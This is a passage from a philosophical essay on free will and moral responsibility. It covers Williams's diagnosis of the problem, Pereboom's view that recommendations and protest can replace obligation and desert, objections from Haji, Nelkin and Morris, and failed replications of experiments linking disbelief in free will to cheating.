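Strawson's account may not go deep enough, however. The excuses he lists might work because the person lacked control, in which case determinism could excuse everyone. That would explain why a murderer's terrible childhood can make people doubt that he deserves blame, even though his malice was real. People can't help feeling resentment, but that doesn't show that resentment is fair. Pereboom thinks resentment is closely tied to the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that friendship and love could do without resentment.

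### Russell on where the problem comes from

Russell finds an earlier version of Strawson's approach in the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. For Hume, blame is a feeling about a person's character, which shows in gestures and emotions as well as in deliberate choices. He accepts that people mostly don't choose their characters but doesn't think this excuses them.

Russell uses Hume to interpret Bernard Williams as trying to show where the free will problem comes from rather than solve it. Russell argues that the problem takes its usual form because the morality system demands a deeper kind of voluntariness than ordinary beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions can provide. Libertarians, who think people have free will and determinism is false, try to find this deeper control. Traditional compatibilists think ordinary freedom is enough to support the system's idea of responsibility.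 Sceptics think nothing can support it and conclude that nobody is responsible. Williams rejects the demand itself and thinks there is no single correct idea of responsibility for philosophers to defend or refute.

Some evidence supports Williams's suspicion that ideas of freedom and blame are often "exaggerated, self-deceiving, sentimental or vindictive". Morris reports experiments by Cory Clark and her colleagues in which participants attributed more free will to someone who had acted immorally than to someone whose action was neutral. The researchers concluded that the wish to punish leads people to believe in free will. That may explain why people exaggerate others' freedom, but it doesn't show that no one has free will.

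Williams's diagnosis works better against desert than against the argument from "ought implies can", which requires only that people could have refrained, not that they chose their own characters. *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* continues a dispute with Nelkin and Pereboom over whether the free will debate could persist without the idea of basic desert. The argument from "ought implies can" is a good reason to think it could.

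Williams can also object to step 1, which Thomas lists in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* as one of nine commitments of the morality system. Williams accepted it only for the "ought" that settles what a person is to do now. So on his view, a woman can say that her brother ought to have visited their mother last week without settling whether he could have gone, given exactly the same past.

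But if the brother was in a coma, she would have to withdraw the remark. Some kind of ability seems to matter even when people judge past conduct, and Williams presumably means the ordinary kind that the coma took away. This brings him close to the compatibilists who read "can" in the weak sense, but he doesn't share the traditional compatibilists' confidence that our ideas about blame can stay unchanged.

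### Pereboom: recommendations without demands

Pereboom denies that anyone has the free agency needed for basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise just for having knowingly acted badly or well. In one of his arguments, a man called Plum is deciding whether to kill a man called White. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish, by just enough to ensure that he decides to do it. Plum has no irresistible urge. He often reasons selfishly anyway, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different. Pereboom expects people to think that Plum doesn't deserve blame. He then argues that if ordinary determinism is true, every killer is in the same position, except that nobody planned the factors beyond his control that ensured his decision.

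The compatibilist Michael McKenna replies that Plum is responsible despite the button. Pereboom accepts that the argument can't force someone with this view to change his mind, but hopes to persuade people who haven't yet taken a side.

Pereboom agrees that if determinism is true and rules out alternatives, it threatens obligation as well as desert. But he distinguishes two uses of "ought". One expresses a *demand* that a particular person do something specific, and implies that she can do it. The other means that something would be good, as when people say that a man who has had a run of undeserved misfortune ought to win the lottery. Nobody has an obligation to make him win, and there may be nothing he can do to win. Pereboom thinks the threat applies only to demands. The other "ought" can also serve as a *recommendation* about how to act in future.

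Pereboom gives the example of a husband who can't control his abusive behaviour. He wouldn't tell the husband that he ought not to have hit his wife yesterday, if this means that the husband failed to do something required of him. He can say that hitting her was bad, and recommend that the husband stop. The recommendation makes sense only if it is reasonable to believe that the husband will become able to stop, and that hearing it may help to motivate him. Pereboom says that "ought", when used to make such a recommendation, does not express a moral obligation.

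Pereboom can also say that the husband acted wrongly, because he rejects step 2. He imagines a psychopath whose disorder left him unable to avoid deceiving somebody. Since the psychopath couldn't have refrained, he had no obligation to refrain, but Pereboom thinks the deception was clearly wrong. He proposes that an act is wrong if it is so much worse than the alternatives that a suitably placed person would be justified in protesting against acts of that type. The main reasons for protesting are to improve the wrongdoer, protect people and repair relationships.

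The wife can therefore tell her husband that what he did was wrong, and ask him to explain himself and to work on changing. She can also leave him for her own safety. But Pereboom doesn't think she can truthfully say that he deserves to suffer.

This gives her more than Spinoza could give Agrippina, whose complaint he could treat only as a report of harm. But most people would say that the wife may protest because her husband wronged her. In Pereboom's account, her husband's act counts as wrong because protest is justified, and protest is justified largely by the good it can do. Pereboom acknowledges that he can't use wrongness to explain why protest is appropriate. He can still say that protest is appropriate when her husband can't improve, because what matters is whether protest against acts of that type is worthwhile. But then the reason for her protest has more to do with the value of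 the practice than with what her husband did to her.

Nelkin raises a similar worry about friendship. She doubts that two people who like each other and enjoy each other's company are friends if neither has any more obligation to help the other than to help a stranger. Pereboom replies that friends can have commitments instead, by which he means recommendations to oneself that one resolves to honour. If one friend seems likely to let the other down, the other can protest. Pereboom says that such commitments serve nearly the same purpose as obligations. The main difference is that a person can't release himself from an obligation to a friend by changing his mind, whereas a resolution seems to last only as long as he keeps it.

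Pereboom also draws on Kant, who held that the moral law applies to God but doesn't oblige him, because God has no desires that could conflict with it. If so, Pereboom argues, obligation can't be essential to the moral law. He suggests that what is essential may be love, meaning goodwill towards everyone who matters morally.

Kant thought that human beings, unlike God, need obligation. Pereboom (2025) explains in *Kant on Free Will* that Kant ultimately justified belief in freedom by people's need to believe in obligation and moral responsibility. This need would be less pressing if recommendations, commitments and protest could replace obligation and desert. Lemos, who defends a libertarian view of free will, argues against Pereboom that denying the free will required for desert significantly weakens the idea of moral obligation.

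### Protecting people who deserve nothing

Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a serious disease. Society may quarantine a carrier even though he isn't to blame for his illness, but it may not treat him more harshly than the danger requires. Spinoza mentioned no such limit in his example of the man with rabies. Pereboom thinks the limit also applies to criminals, which would rule out inflicting suffering as retribution and would protect people who pose no danger.

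Haji objects that Pereboom isn't entitled to this limit if he gives up obligation. Saying that society "may not" do something means that doing it would be impermissible, and a right to liberty normally implies that others are obligated to respect it. If nothing is permissible or impermissible, quarantine is no more permissible than torture.

Pereboom answers by treating respect for rights as one of the good consequences that make some actions better than others. Torture is then much worse than quarantine, even if nobody is obliged to avoid it. Nelkin points out that on this view it might be better to violate one person's rights to prevent several other violations. She borrows a comparison from the British philosopher Philippa Foot between being told "don't shout" and being told to make sure there is no shouting, which someone might do by shouting.

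The standard example is a magistrate who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. Pereboom replies that people almost always discover such schemes, and that the loss of confidence in the courts would be a disaster. He also says that if the riot would kill enough people, it becomes less clear that framing the man is wrong. This is a reasonable answer to most real cases, but it makes the innocent man's protection depend partly on the chance that somebody will find out, whereas most people think he has a complaint even if nobody ever finds out.

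Morris thinks that sceptics about free will should give up the words "right" and "wrong". Pereboom criticises philosophers who keep the phrase "free will" while changing what it means, and insists that they stay close to ordinary usage. Morris argues that ordinary people connect wrongdoing with deserved punishment, and that Pereboom therefore changes the meaning of "wrong" in the same way. Morris concludes that Pereboom must either allow others to revise "free will" or stop calling acts wrong.

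The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is partly about words. Pereboom could give up the word "wrong" without losing any of his theory. He could still say that the husband's act was very bad, that the wife is justified in protesting, and that the husband doesn't deserve to suffer for it. The substantive disagreement is about whether people are ever required to act, or whether it would only be better if they did, and barring the word "wrong" wouldn't settle that.

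Suppose Ana left, and her past determined that she would. Haji's argument implies that she did nothing wrong, unless "can" has its weak sense, in which she could have stayed because she would have if she had wanted to. Strawson would say that if she left out of contempt for her father, determinism gives him no reason to stop resenting it. Pereboom would let her father protest and ask her to make amends, but would deny that she deserved to suffer. Before she left, Pereboom could have recommended that she keep her promise, without saying that it bound her.

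### Does disbelief in free will change how people behave?

Some philosophers, such as Saul Smilansky, have argued that undermining belief in free will could be catastrophic for moral behaviour. Others, including Pereboom, expect benefits, because people would stop wanting wrongdoers to suffer. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known experiments on the subject in 2008.

Their first experiment had 30 participants, who read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage denied free will, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The participants then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer and were paid for each correct answer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read the passage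 denying free will cheated more often.

In the second experiment, 122 people were divided among five groups. Some read 15 statements supporting determinism, while others read statements supporting free will or neutral ones. They then answered questions from a graduate entrance exam for a dollar per correct answer, and in three of the groups they could cheat without anyone finding out. The group that read the determinist statements and could cheat took away the most money.

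Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. Zwaan (2013) tried the first experiment online and found no effect. A large project to replicate psychological studies also failed to reproduce it in 2015. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested whether a confusing passage and an unreliable questionnaire had caused that failure, but improved materials made no difference compared with the originals. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five further studies with 162 to 982 participants. They describe their attempts as largely unsuccessful, and found it hard even to change people's beliefs reliably.

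The table gives effect sizes, which measure the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated the figures for the original experiments.

| Study | Participants | Effect on belief in free will | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 30 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second experiment | 122 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
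| Zwaan | 152 | No effect found | No effect found |
| Buttrick and colleagues | 621 | 0.06, not reliable | 0.08, not reliable |

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They found that arguments against free will reduce belief in it, but only slightly (average effect size 0.29). The effect was 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured more striking results. The researchers found no evidence that these changes in belief affected people's later behaviour.

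As Nautilus points out, this is not definitive evidence that there is no effect. The analysis of cheating included only eight experiments. But the results make it unlikely that reading a short text has an effect as large as the one reported in 2008. The researchers also found no evidence of a change in willingness to punish, which is disappointing for philosophers who hope that disbelief in free will makes people less vindictive.

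Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because texts that deny free will also change other beliefs. In the combined analysis, these texts reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, about as much as belief in free will. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* reports that belief in dualism is the better predictor of whether people help others.

As Vohs and Schooler acknowledged, this evidence could not settle whether people have free will. A false belief can still make people behave better. The evidence also could not settle whether obligation survives without free will. The experimenters counted taking unearned money as immoral, which assumes that the participants ought not to have taken it. Those who cheated did nothing wrong if the argument from "ought implies can" succeeds and acted wrongly if it fails, whatever effect the texts had on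 them.

The experiments are relevant to the practical question of whether philosophers do harm by telling the public that free will is an illusion. So far there is little sign that they do. But the participants only read one passage before an arithmetic test. Hardly any of them can have come to believe that nobody could have acted otherwise, let alone lived with that conviction for years.
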